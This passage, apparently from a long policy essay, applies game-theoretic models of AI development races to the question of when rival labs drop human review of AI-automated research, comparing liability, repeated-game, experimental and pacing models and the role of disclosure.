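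The same reasoning makes it more practical to penalize a lab for cutting oversight than to penalize it after a catastrophe. In the two-lab example, a lab never gains more than 30% of the prize by cutting oversight, whatever its rival does, so a guaranteed penalty of that size would protect oversight at any level of danger. If the lab paid only after a catastrophe, and the chance of one was 1%, the penalty would have to be about 30 times the prize, and the catastrophe might leave nobody to collect it. A regulator could fine a lab for starting a large training run without human approval, but only if it could detect the missing approval.

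### Firms that wait for a rival's mistakes

Losses that fall on the firm itself do not cancel out, so they can stop a race without a special penalty from a regulator. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release an AI product now or spend a period testing it first. A firm that releases an unsafe product incurs a liability and then withdraws the product. A firm that releases a safe product first keeps more than half of the market after the other firm enters.

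Early release represents using research that no person has reviewed, and testing represents review. The comparison works less well for research inside a lab, where an accident may not involve customers and may never become public.

The table applies their formulas to a case where testing finds every fault, the early firm keeps 90% of the market, and both periods count equally. Each product has a 55% chance of being unsafe, and either both are safe or both are unsafe.

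| Liability, as a multiple of one period's monopoly profit | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 0.82 | Both release early, which also maximises their joint profit |
| 0.82 to 1.15 | Both release early, although both would earn more by waiting |
| 1.15 to 1.47 | Both release early or both wait, depending on what they expect |
| Above 1.47 | Both wait |

As the liability rises, the race changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a coordination game and then stops. Choi and colleagues attribute the coordination game to a fear of missing out. The game arises partly because two firms that release together split the market and therefore the expected liability. Labs that both cut oversight would not halve each other's losses, so this part of the model probably doesn't apply to cutting oversight.

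Correlated failures increase the pressure to race in this example. If the two products tend to be safe or unsafe together, a firm that waits is more likely to face an established rival. If they failed independently, a liability of 1.11 would be enough to make both firms wait. AI labs use similar methods, so their failures are probably correlated to some degree.

Correlation can also encourage caution, because one firm's accident is then a warning about the other's product. Suppose testing catches only 80% of unsafe products, the firm that releases first keeps 60% of the market, and the liability equals one period's profit. If the products are 56% likely to be unsafe, one firm releases and the other waits. At 59% both wait, even though they would earn more in total if one released.

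A lab could similarly keep its reviewers while it watches a rival that has dropped them. This works only if any accident at the rival is visible and survivable, and the advantage of going first isn't too large. Labs can often hide failures in their internal research, so their rivals may learn little from them.

Choi and colleagues also calculate the liability that would align a firm's interests with society's. It is D/(1 + C), where D is the total harm from an accident and C is what consumers gain for each unit of profit. If an accident does harm of 100 and consumers gain 4 for each 1 of profit, the liability should be 20, because the firm receives only a fifth of the benefit. This is much less than Tan's 2D, largely because Tan counts no benefit to anyone except the two players. Liability at this level does not stop the firms from racing each other, so Choi and colleagues also recommend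 reducing first-mover advantages or regulating releases directly.

### Which losses protect oversight

The effect of each loss depends on whether the rival still has its reviewers.

| Loss from weak oversight | Who bears it | Effect while the rival keeps oversight | Effect once the rival has cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruined research | The lab | Protects oversight | Protects oversight |
| Legal claims after an accident | The lab, up to what it can pay | Protects oversight if claims are likely and large | Same |
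| Lost customers | The lab, if customers can find a more careful rival | Protects oversight | Little |
| Stricter rules for the whole industry | All labs | Protects oversight if the lab expects its own cut to bring them | Little, unless another careless lab makes them more likely |
| Catastrophe | All labs | Protects oversight if the danger is high enough | None, unless another careless lab adds danger |

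In the two-lab example with p at 10%, a lab gains 0.22 by cutting oversight first and 0.27 by cutting it after its rival. If it expects private losses of more than 0.27 from a cut, it keeps oversight whatever the rival does.

Legal claims could reach that level for accidents that are fairly common and easy to trace to one lab. They are weak against rare disasters, because a company can't pay more than it owns. A lab that cuts oversight loses customers only if they have a better lab to switch to. If every lab has cut its oversight, customers who dislike this have no reason to switch, so a lab no longer bears this loss when it might otherwise consider restoring its reviewers.

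A lab bears the loss from ruined research even if no court or customer finds out, so the risk of that loss is a more dependable reason to keep human oversight than the risk of lawsuits or lost customers. But, like the pursuit of speed, it gives the lab little reason to keep the reviewers who look for falsified safety tests. The lab may lose nothing from a falsified test until the fault it hid causes an accident, which would harm the lab's rivals as well.

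## Repeated races, and what players do when they fall behind

Most of the models described so far let a lab choose its level of safety only once. In practice, a lab decides with each new experiment whether to wait for a reviewer, and it may know some of what its rivals did last time. *To regulate or not*, by the computer scientist The Anh Han and colleagues, models the race as a series of such decisions. Han also worked on the later studies that varied the game and tested it with people and language models, so they are not independent checks on the original model.

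### When unsafe play spreads

Two developers race over W rounds, and in each round both choose to play safe or unsafe. The game has these other parameters:

- s is the speed of unsafe development, compared with 1 for safe development.
- c is what a developer pays for safety in a round.
- b is the income from each round, which the developers split in proportion to their speed.
- B is the prize for finishing first, which they share if they tie.
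- p_r is the chance that a developer who always plays unsafe has a setback and loses all its earnings. Playing unsafe half the time halves this chance.
- p_fo is the chance in each round that unsafe work comes to light, which costs the developer that round's income.

A safe round can represent waiting for human review, and s can represent how much faster the research goes without waiting. Only the lab that has a setback bears the loss, so the basic game leaves out catastrophes that hit every lab.

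Han and colleagues simulate 100 developers who race in pairs and tend to copy whoever earns more. Some always play safe, some always play unsafe, and some start safe and then repeat their rival's last move.

In a short race for a large prize, the income from each round hardly matters. Two safe developers expect half the prize each. So do two unsafe ones, but they get it s times sooner and might lose it in a setback. The model measures earnings per round, so both developers do better by playing safe if

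p_r > 1 − 1/s

Safe play needs a higher risk than this before it spreads. Against an even mix of rivals, an unsafe developer wins the whole prize from the safe ones and half of it from the unsafe ones. A safe developer wins half from the safe ones and nothing from the rest. Unsafe play therefore wins three times as much, and safe play spreads only if

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s)

When s is 1.5, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, unsafe play spreads even though everyone would earn more if all played safe. Han and colleagues conclude that rules against unsafe play help in this range. Above 78% developers play safe anyway, and below 33% the rules would reduce everyone's earnings. Copying the rival's last move makes no difference in a short race, because a developer who starts safe against an unsafe rival is behind after one round and never catches up.

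Amdahl's formula gives values of s for human oversight. The table assumes, as before, that 20% of the original work waits for people and that AI does the rest k times faster.

| AI speed on its part (k) | Speed gained by not waiting (s) | Risk above which both labs earn more with review | Risk above which review spreads, two labs | Same, five labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 17% | 72% | 93% |
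| 10 | 2.8 | 64% | 88% | 97% |
| 100 | 20.8 | 95% | 98% | 99.6% |

Faster AI and more developers both make review harder to sustain. With N developers, the 3 in the formula becomes N × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N), which is about 11.4 for five. A larger group is more likely to include at least one developer that plays unsafe and takes the prize.

The third column shows that when k is 100, research without review ranks as the better outcome even if a setback is 90% likely. This is because the model measures welfare by the developers' own earnings per round, which leaves out everyone else and treats a disaster as lost income. That may be reasonable for a failed product, but not for a catastrophe. The thresholds for which behavior spreads don't depend on this measure, so they are more useful here than the claims about where regulation does harm.

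In a long race for a distant prize, the income from each round matters more. Suppose b is 4, c is 1 and unsafe work is never detected. Two developers then earn more by playing safe if p_r is above 50%, but developers who copy their rival's last move can displace unsafe ones once p_r is above 25%. Those who copy lose little from one slow round, and an unsafe developer loses its advantage as soon as they respond. When p_r is between 25% and 50%, developers are therefore more careful than would maximise their earnings, and Han and colleagues suggest encouraging them to take risks.

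The threat of losing a round's income after an inspection can deter unsafe play in a long race, but in a short race that income is trivial next to the prize. If labs believe a decisive lead is only a few rounds away, small fines for skipping human review would not change their behavior much.

Han and colleagues also model a setback that hits the safe rival too. In a short race this changes nothing, since the safe rival has already lost the prize. In a long race, a fully shared setback raises the 25% threshold to 50%, because safe developers no longer escape the damage.

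### Developers with unequal influence

In the original game, any developer can meet any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2022) places developers in networks where each races against and copies only its neighbours. The results barely change when every developer has four neighbours. But when a few developers have many neighbours and most have few, unsafe play becomes much less common in short races where safety would be better for all.

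In such races, the developers with the most links tend to play safe, and others follow them. Cimpeanu and colleagues also set some of these developers to always play safe. In short races, a few of them considerably reduce unsafe play. In long races with 1,000 developers, making only the one with the most links always play safe usually leads all the others to do the same, even when more risk would have brought higher payoffs.

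This effect depends on adding up a developer's earnings from all its races, which makes well-connected developers rich and leads others to imitate them. It nearly disappears when Cimpeanu and colleagues divide earnings by the number of links. The leading AI labs also all compete with each other, which is closer to the original game. So it may not follow that one respected lab could protect human oversight by keeping its own reviewers. The result may apply better to smaller developers that copy a leading lab's practices.

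### People in the race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), by Elias Fernández Domingos and Han, reports what people did in a version of this game. The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 340 finished. Their average age was about 28, and 44% were from South Africa.

Each participant played a company racing against one other participant. A safe move took the company forward one step and an unsafe move 1.5 steps. If both players chose the safe move, each earned 1 point, and if both chose the unsafe move, each earned 2. If their moves differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the safe one 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last, for an average of nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth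 £2, and tied players split the prize.

Unsafe moves raised a player's risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% for someone who never played safe. Only a player who won or tied could have a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned. The players could see each other's previous move, risk and progress.

The table gives the average earnings of players who never change their move, using Domingos and Han's formulas.

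| Moves | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always unsafe, against a safe rival | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Both always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always safe, against an unsafe rival | 5 | 5 | 5 |

When the maximum risk is 10%, unsafe play is better whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, a player who expects a safe rival does better by always playing safe than by always playing unsafe, as in a coordination game. But a player can also play unsafe just once. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, a player who does this against a rival who always plays safe wins the prize with a setback risk of only about 7%, and earns 103 on average. A lab could be similarly tempted to skip one review and keep the rest, although the game exaggerates this temptation by giving the whole prize to a player who is half a step ahead.

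Participants played unsafe about 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and about 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Before collecting data, Domingos and Han had predicted safer play at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. They added the 10% group later, which could partly explain its higher rate of unsafe play. The effect was small to moderate, about a third of a standard deviation. Participants' appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles before the race, didn't predict how they played.

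The rival's last move was the best predictor of whether a participant would play unsafe. If the rival had just played unsafe, the odds that the participant would too were about 2.4 times as high, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%. Participants who began with an unsafe move were also somewhat more likely to make unsafe moves later.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. After a round in which both players had been safe, the odds of an unsafe move fell by about 26% for each step a player was ahead. This result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is no longer significant if the analysis leaves out the player's opening move. Players who had just made an unsafe move were instead estimated to be slightly more likely to make another if they were ahead. A simpler analysis, which assumes that position matters equally after every kind of round,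 finds no clear effect.

Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect. Some pairs may simply have been more reckless than others, which would make each player appear to respond to the other. The effect of the rival's last move shrinks when the analysis accounts for each pair's general level of unsafe play. If a player's own last move was safe, an unsafe move by the rival raises the odds that the player's next move is unsafe by a factor of 1.3, compared with 1.9 before the adjustment. The smaller figure is not quite statistically significant. People probably do respond to their rivals, since copying the other player is common in repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments, but the size of the response here is uncertain.

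People also responded to danger much less than the theory predicts. In a simulation where players readily copy the most successful strategies, unsafe play falls from 98% to 2% as the maximum risk rises from 60% to 90%. The simulation fits the human data best when success hardly affects which strategies players copy, so that they have only about a 62% chance of copying one that earns 50 points more. If companies are equally insensitive to danger, the exact thresholds in these models will poorly predict when companies cut human oversight.

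### Language models in the race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), by Phu-Hoa Pham and colleagues, has language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the same game, each against copies of itself. The table compares seven of the models with the human participants over the first five rounds. The last column gives the factor that best predicted unsafe moves.

| Player | Unsafe moves | Best predictor |
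|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Position in the race |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | None stands out |
| People | 56% | Rival's last move |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | Maximum risk |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Between 73% and 83% | Rival's last move |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | Maximum risk |

GPT-5.4-nano played unsafe almost exactly as often as people did, but in different situations. The models' play also varied much less than people's. Pham and colleagues used software to sort the races into eleven common patterns of play. People's races included all eleven, while every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into one of two. Claude Opus 5 almost always played unsafe when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, which is closer to the theory's predictions than people's play was.

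Describing a model's company executive as risk-seeking rather than cautious raised the model's unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, whereas people's own appetite for risk made almost no difference to their play. If a lab let its models decide when to ask for human review, the wording of their instructions would probably matter more than the state of the race.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small model outside the seven, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. Larger models may do better, but the study doesn't report this test for them.

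Pham and colleagues had two small OpenAI models play the race with more than two companies. In races of three, four and five companies, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither model showed the steady rise that the formula for N developers might suggest. The test is weak because adding companies also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions, and the study had no matching two-company race.

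In these larger races, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last. When its instructions described a risk-seeking executive, it played unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). Pham and colleagues think this may be because unsafe moves put a company in the lead, so the leaders are disproportionately reckless players. The same process could explain why people who were ahead after an unsafe move tended to make another.

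### Which lab cuts oversight first

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader with a small lead gives up safety to stay in front. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the 2022 model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a competitor that is fairly close behind gambles on risky technology if the rivalry is hostile. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a competitor gives up the race if it can see that it is far behind.

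All three can happen in the human experiment's game, depending on the gap. The next table shows how much of the prize a player gains by playing unsafe instead of safe in the final round. It leaves out the risk of a setback and the small payments for each round.

| Position before the final round | If the rival plays safe | If the rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 50 | 50 |
| Half a step ahead | 0 | 50 |
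| Half a step behind | 50 | 0 |
| A full step or more ahead or behind | 0 | 0 |

Players have the strongest reason to cut safety when they are level. A player slightly ahead gains by cutting safety if it expects its rival to do so, and a player slightly behind gains by cutting safety if it expects the leader to stay careful. If the gap is larger, neither player can change who wins by cutting safety.

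If the leader sacrifices safety to protect a small lead, both labs drop some human oversight, but the runner-up keeps less than the leader. If labs that fall behind take more risks to catch up, a close second or third lab cuts oversight first, and the leader may then cut its own in response. If a lab far behind stops competing, it has no competitive reason to cut oversight, and the leader can keep its human reviewers.

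However, giving up the race doesn't always make players careful. In the experiment, a player with no hope of winning still earned more in each round by playing unsafe, and risked no setback because only winners could have one. Some participants who fell behind may have played unsafe because they had nothing to lose, not because they hoped to catch up. A lab that has stopped competing for first place could similarly drop its reviewers to save money, although its agents could still cause an accident.

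On balance, a lab close behind the leader seems the most likely to drop human oversight first. This conclusion is tentative because the models that predict it are about states and technologies, and there is little evidence for it from people. The leader could instead drop oversight first, because it probably has the fastest agents and so, by Amdahl's formula, gains the most speed from not waiting for people.

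### From players to companies

Like AI companies, Domingos and Han's participants had to choose between speed and safety without knowing how long the race would last. But they played for a few pounds over about 20 minutes, and each decided alone. A company has much more to lose, and it has staff who can object, as well as customers, investors and lawyers. These differences could make companies either more careful or less.

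Participants in the game also had information that companies lack. They knew the maximum risk exactly, and saw after every round whether their rival had played safe. A lab can rarely see how much human review its rivals keep, so it would have to respond to rumours and to the pace of their releases. If a rival released faster because it had better ideas, the lab could wrongly conclude that the rival had cut oversight, and cut its own in response. No one labels a lab's choices "safe" and "unsafe" either, so an engineer who lets an agent merge code overnight may not think of it as a decision about safety.

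The experiment is therefore modest evidence that a cut by one competitor makes another cut more likely, and poor evidence about how often companies would cut. The language models' play is even weaker evidence about companies, because it varies so much between models and with the wording of their instructions.

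## When rival labs can hold back together

People in Domingos and Han's experiment were more likely to play unsafe after their rival had just done so. A lab that expects this response may decide not to cut its own oversight first. In two 2026 papers, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh work out when that expectation is enough to stop a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* lets firms speed up and slow down as often as they like, while in *Racing to Ruin* a firm that stops can never start again.

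### Racing and pacing

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that each choose a speed from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds, so a year at full speed adds one unit. A safety threshold rises by g units a year, where g is less than one, so a firm at full speed gains on it. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. If that firm is above it, both firms face a risk of disaster, which may grow with the distance. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

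The threshold can stand for the limit of what people understand about the research, such as how the newest systems work and what the agents did to build them. Staff can follow a lab's research while the lab is below the threshold, but above it the lab relies on results that nobody has properly understood. Human review affects the danger only by slowing a lab down.

A firm's profit rises by α for each unit of its own capability and falls by β for each unit of its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms' profits rise when they advance together.

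Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. A firm that follows the *racing* strategy always goes at full speed. *Pacing* means advancing no faster than safety does, or pausing until it catches up, and the pacing strategy depends on where the firms are:

- If they are level and below the threshold, they race up to it and then advance at speed g.
- If they are level and above the threshold, they pause until it catches up. If they are too far above it, they race on.
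- If one firm is behind, it races to catch up. The leader decides when to slow down and let it.

### When both firms gain by pacing

Suppose that firms discount future profits by 5% a year (r = 0.05), that racing together raises each firm's profit by 4% a year (α − β = 0.04), and that the threshold rises at half of full speed (g = 0.5). The hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. Two firms that start at the threshold and pace together face no danger, and their profits grow by 2% a year. In multiples of a firm's current annual profit, the two outcomes are worth

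joint pacing = 1 / (r − g(α − β)) = 1 / (0.05 − 0.02) = 33.3

joint racing = 1 / (r − (α − β) + hazard) = 1 / (0.01 + hazard)

Joint racing is worth 50 if the hazard is 1% a year and 25 if it is 3%. At 2%, racing and holding back together are worth the same.

When the hazard is 1%, both firms earn more from racing than from pacing together, so the race is not a failure to cooperate. They accept a disaster that is certain eventually, after 100 years on average, because they lose only their later profits. The model leaves out the harm to everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms counted some of that harm. If they don't, greater trust between them won't help at hazards this low, and only an outside rule would slow them down.

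If the hazard grows with distance from the threshold, the same comparison works with an *effective hazard*, an average of the hazards that racing firms would face, weighted toward the years that matter most to their expected profits.

### Whether one firm would break away

Two firms can both prefer pacing and still fail to keep to it, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Whether either would abandon it depends on how the other would respond.

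Suppose that α is 8%, β is 4% and the hazard is 3%. If both firms keep pacing, each gets 33.3. If one breaks away and its rival immediately starts racing too, the firm that broke away gets only 25 from the joint race. If the rival never responded, breaking away would be worth 50. In this example, both firms keep pacing because each expects the other to respond.

Fudenberg and Koh find three regions of danger:

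| Hazard | In the example | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 2% | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | 2% to 4% | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 4% | Pacing only |

The cutoffs depend on how much profit a firm gives up by holding back for a year. If both firms pace for a year instead of racing, both end up half a unit less capable, and each loses half of 4%, or 2%, of its later profits. If a leader slows down while its rival keeps racing, the leader loses half of 8%, or 4%. In return, the firms avoid that year's hazard, the chance of losing everything. Pacing together is therefore worthwhile when the hazard is above 2%, and a leader gains by slowing down alone when it is above 4%.

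Below the lower cutoff, pacing cannot last, because either firm can race and get at least the value of a joint race, whatever its rival does. In the example with a 1% hazard, a joint race is worth 50 and pacing is worth 33.3.

Above the upper cutoff, racing fails because neither firm can expect the other to keep racing whatever happens. If two firms are level and only one slows down, the danger is as great as before, because the firm still racing determines it. But once that firm is ahead, its own speed determines the danger, and it gains by slowing down.

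Between the cutoffs, the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up, but the rival never stops racing. The first firm's payoff is about 1.5% lower than if it had raced throughout. If the rival had been willing to hold back too, the same slowdown would have led to a permanently safe outcome.

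Firms can also sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if any firm departs from it. Fudenberg and Koh show that, if the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this threat works whenever each firm prefers permanent pacing to a joint race. It would be risky for AI labs, because a lab that wrongly concluded that its rival had dropped its reviewers would start a race that neither could end. The pacing strategy allows recovery from such a mistake, because a firm that falls behind catches up and the two can then slow down together.

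Restraint also has to begin early enough. While firms above the threshold wait for it to catch up, their profits don't grow and the hazard continues. With a hazard of 3%, two equally advanced firms will pause if the threshold will take less than about 6.4 years to reach them, and keep racing if it will take longer. With a hazard of 5%, the limit is about 12.5 years. Labs that let their research run too far ahead of what people understand could therefore lose their reason to stop, even if both would have held back at the start.

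Pacing isn't always the most profitable way to cooperate. Between the cutoffs, if the discount rate plus the hazard is less than α, both firms do better in another equilibrium, where they take turns developing beyond the threshold. Each accepts some danger now in return for its own turn later. In the example, this condition holds at a hazard of 2.5%. Labs that trust each other may therefore cooperate to share the profits of risky research rather than to make it safe.

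Faster progress in safety lowers both cutoffs. If the threshold rose at three quarters of full speed, the cutoffs would fall to 1% and 2%. Faster AI raises them if people's understanding doesn't keep up. If AI doubled the top speed of research and people learned no faster, a year of joint pacing would cost each firm 6% of its later profits instead of 2%, so the firms would prefer pacing only if the hazard were at least 6%.

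### When a rival's progress is hidden

Labs usually use an AI system internally before releasing it. Fudenberg and Koh add this to their model by assuming that new capability stays hidden for a fixed lag, then becomes public and starts to produce profit and danger. A firm that stops holding back can then build a lead for the whole lag before its rival responds.

The table applies their formulas to the example. The first three values are multiples of current annual profit.

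| Hazard a year | Both pace | Both race | One races and the rival never finds out | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 33.3 | 33.3 | 100 | None |
| 2.5% | 33.3 | 28.6 | 67 | 9 years |
| 3% | 33.3 | 25 | 50 | 20 years |
| 3.5% | 33.3 | 22.2 | 40 | 39 years |
| 4% | 33.3 | 20 | 33.3 | No limit |

Just above the lower cutoff, even a short lag can end pacing. At 4% and above, secrecy doesn't matter, because a firm would not gain by breaking away even if its rival never responded.

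The lags in the table are long because the rates in the example are low. If every rate, including the hazard, were ten times as high, the 20 years would become two. For labs whose capabilities and revenues change within months, a delay of a few months could matter.

With any lag, joint racing is also an equilibrium, however high the hazard. Secrecy therefore makes pacing harder to sustain. But Fudenberg and Koh use a weaker test of equilibrium in this part of the paper, one that doesn't require that a firm would really carry out its threats, so the result doesn't show that secret races would survive when the hazard is very high.

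Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. They suggest an embedded evaluator, where an outside organisation, such as the AI model tester METR, tracks research inside the firm.

Even after a release, labs can rarely see how much human review their rivals keep. The lag before they find out could therefore be longer than the time between building a model and releasing it, and in some cases they might never know. An embedded evaluator would have to examine how a lab does its research as well as what its models can do.

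The extension also fits automated research poorly because it assumes a hidden model can't cause a disaster until the firm deploys it. Research agents can do harm inside a lab before any release, so if one lab secretly drops its human review, its rival may be exposed to the danger before it can respond.

### Firms that stop for good

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask how far firms would go without an agreement.

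In the model, two firms advance at the same speed until they stop, and neither can restart. The danger comes only from pushing the technology further, so it ends once both have stopped, while they continue to earn profits from what they have built. The nearest equivalent for oversight is a lab that permanently refuses to automate its research beyond a certain point. Few companies could bind themselves that firmly, so the model probably overstates how reliable stopping would be.

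Suppose each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and both know they are rational. Then neither goes beyond the point where the hazard equals the rate at which another step would raise its own profit if its rival stood still. If one firm stops there, the other has no reason to continue alone, because the next step would add more danger than profit. Each firm can therefore stop at that point and rely on its rival to do the same.

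This limit can still allow a lot of danger. Suppose α is 8% and β is 4%, as before, and the hazard starts at 1% a year and doubles every five years. The firms stop when the hazard reaches 8%, after 15 years, with a 40% chance of disaster by then. Stopping at 4%, after ten years, would have maximized their joint profits, with a 19% chance of disaster. They go too far because each firm counts the profit it gains from another step but not the profit its rival loses. So even if labs could fully observe each other's oversight, a common rule could still make them safer and more profitable.

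Competition also sets a lower limit on how far the leading firm goes. The firm always goes at least as far as it would have if its rival had made no progress.

### Late news and doubts about the rival

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that when one firm stops, its rival finds out only after a delay. During that delay, the firm that stopped earns less as its rival advances, and it is still exposed to the danger its rival creates.

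In the paper's main numerical example, the hazard is high enough that disaster ends a race after one year on average. For each firm, both stopping at once is worth ten years of current profit, racing forever is worth 1.2 years, and stopping alone without the rival ever noticing is worth 0.7 years. If a firm takes more than 15 years on average to learn that its rival has stopped, neither gains by stopping first, so racing until disaster is an equilibrium. Both stopping at once is also an equilibrium.

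If news travels faster than that, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium. But each would rather stop second, so they may hold out for a while. When news travels quickly, they don't hold out for long, because outlasting a rival gives a firm an advantage only until it learns that the rival has stopped.

A firm may also doubt that its rival will ever stop. Fudenberg and Koh call a firm that never stops "crazy", but an AI company could behave this way just because its leaders think the danger is small. The table shows what happens in their example if news takes two years on average to arrive.

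| Confidence that the rival is rational | What two rational firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Race until disaster in every equilibrium |
| 9% to 17% | Stop at once or race until disaster, depending on what they expect |
| Above 17% | May stop at once, and the chance that they race forever has an upper limit |

The upper limit in the last row falls quickly as trust grows. At 30% confidence, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most 25%.

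Firms in this example would stop even when they are only 20% confident in each other, because racing is almost worthless. With the slower profit growth from the earlier example and a hazard of 10% a year, firms race until disaster in every equilibrium unless they are at least 36% confident, and the middle zone disappears. How much trust labs need therefore depends heavily on how dangerous they think the race is.

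Detecting sooner that a rival has stopped can worsen outcomes before it improves them. Firms may stop together on an expected date, or one may stop first and hope the other follows. Faster detection helps a firm that stops first, because a rational rival will follow sooner. But it makes stopping together harder to sustain. A firm that is supposed to stop on the expected date can carry on until it has proof that its rival has stopped, and the sooner that proof arrives, the less it loses by waiting.

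At 8% confidence in the main example, the firms can stop together if news takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive. If it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, each firm prefers to wait for proof and neither will go first, so every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it takes less than seven months, the firms are in the high-trust zone.

This harm occurs only when confidence is between about 7% and 12%, so it isn't a general reason to keep labs' oversight secret. But it suggests that a slightly better way of checking whether rivals have kept their reviewers could weaken a fragile understanding between labs, because each might wait to see the others' results before reinstating or extending its own review.

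### Why information helps in one model and hurts in another

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing more about rivals' capabilities can make a race more dangerous, because each team chooses its precautions once and can't respond when a rival reduces its precautions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond, so openness helps them hold back. With a hazard of 3%, for example, breaking away is worth less to a firm than pacing if its rival responds promptly.

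A lab that learns the race is close is more tempted to cut oversight, though less so if it knows its rival would notice. The most useful disclosure would therefore show rivals whether a lab still waits for its reviewers, while revealing little about how capable its unreleased models are. This may be difficult in practice, because an evaluator who reports that a lab has sped up also reveals something about its capabilities.

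### Why great danger ends one race and not another

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a high enough hazard rules out a permanent race. In Tan's model, the severity of a shared catastrophe doesn't affect when players start racing, because a player faces the same catastrophe whether it leads or follows.

The same cancellation can occur in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If two firms are level and one is certain that its rival will race forever, slowing down won't make it any safer, so the danger gives it no reason to slow down. Tan assumes that certainty, but the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model keep choosing their speeds, so a rival that gets ahead may want to slow down for its own sake.

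A firm that falls behind also loses less in Fudenberg and Koh's model than in Tan's winner-takes-all case. The less capable firm still earns a profit, so it has something to protect, whereas Tan's follower gets nothing even if the AGI is safe.

"High danger" also means different things in the two models. Tan varies how bad the ruin would be, while Fudenberg and Koh vary how likely a disaster is. The likelihood doesn't cancel completely in Tan's model either. In the earlier example, players start racing when the AGI is worth 12.5 if it is 80% likely to be safe, but wait until it is worth 20 if it is only 50% likely to be safe.

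Fudenberg and Koh's model seems closer to most decisions about human oversight, because a lab can keep revising them. Tan's model may fit better near the end of a race, if a lab believes that handing its research to AI systems now would give it a permanent lead.

*Racing to Ruin* contains a further case, in which the danger remains even after every firm has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh find that a firm then stops only when

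rate at which another step raises its profit ≤ increase in hazard / (discount rate + hazard)

Suppose another year of progress would raise a firm's profit by 8% and add one percentage point to the annual hazard, and the discount rate is 5%. If the hazard is already 2%, the right-hand side is 14%, which exceeds the 8% gain, so the firm stops. If the hazard is already 10%, the right-hand side is only 6.7%, so the firm continues. Fudenberg and Koh describe this as having "nothing left to lose", because a firm that is already likely to lose its future profits gives up less by adding to the hazard.

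In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the danger also continues during a pause, but it ends when the threshold catches up. Whether high danger restrains a lab therefore depends on whether holding back can reduce that danger. A lab has a reason to slow down if its staff could still come to understand its agents' work. If they no longer could, the same danger might make its leaders think that more automation would change little.

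### Two firms and a threshold that rises by itself

Both papers model only two firms. Fudenberg and Koh note that their argument for the upper limit in *Racing to Ruin* extends to more firms, but they don't extend the results on trust. More rivals would probably make the conditions for trust harder to meet. If a lab is 90% confident in each of four rivals and treats them as independent, it is only 66% confident in all four.

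For human oversight, the bigger limitation is that the safety threshold rises at the same rate whatever the firms do, whereas people's understanding of research grows only if they study it. In Gan's model, safety knowledge comes partly from the computing power labs devote to safety research, although he assumes that learning would continue at half its normal rate even if labs devoted none.

A lab that dropped its reviewers could therefore speed up its own research and also raise the minimum hazard at which labs can sustain pacing. This could remove the incentive to restore human oversight. If g fell from 0.5 to 0.25 in the main example, the lower cutoff would rise from 2% to 3%. Two labs facing a hazard of 2.5% could then no longer sustain pacing, because they would lose more than they gained by waiting for people to catch up.

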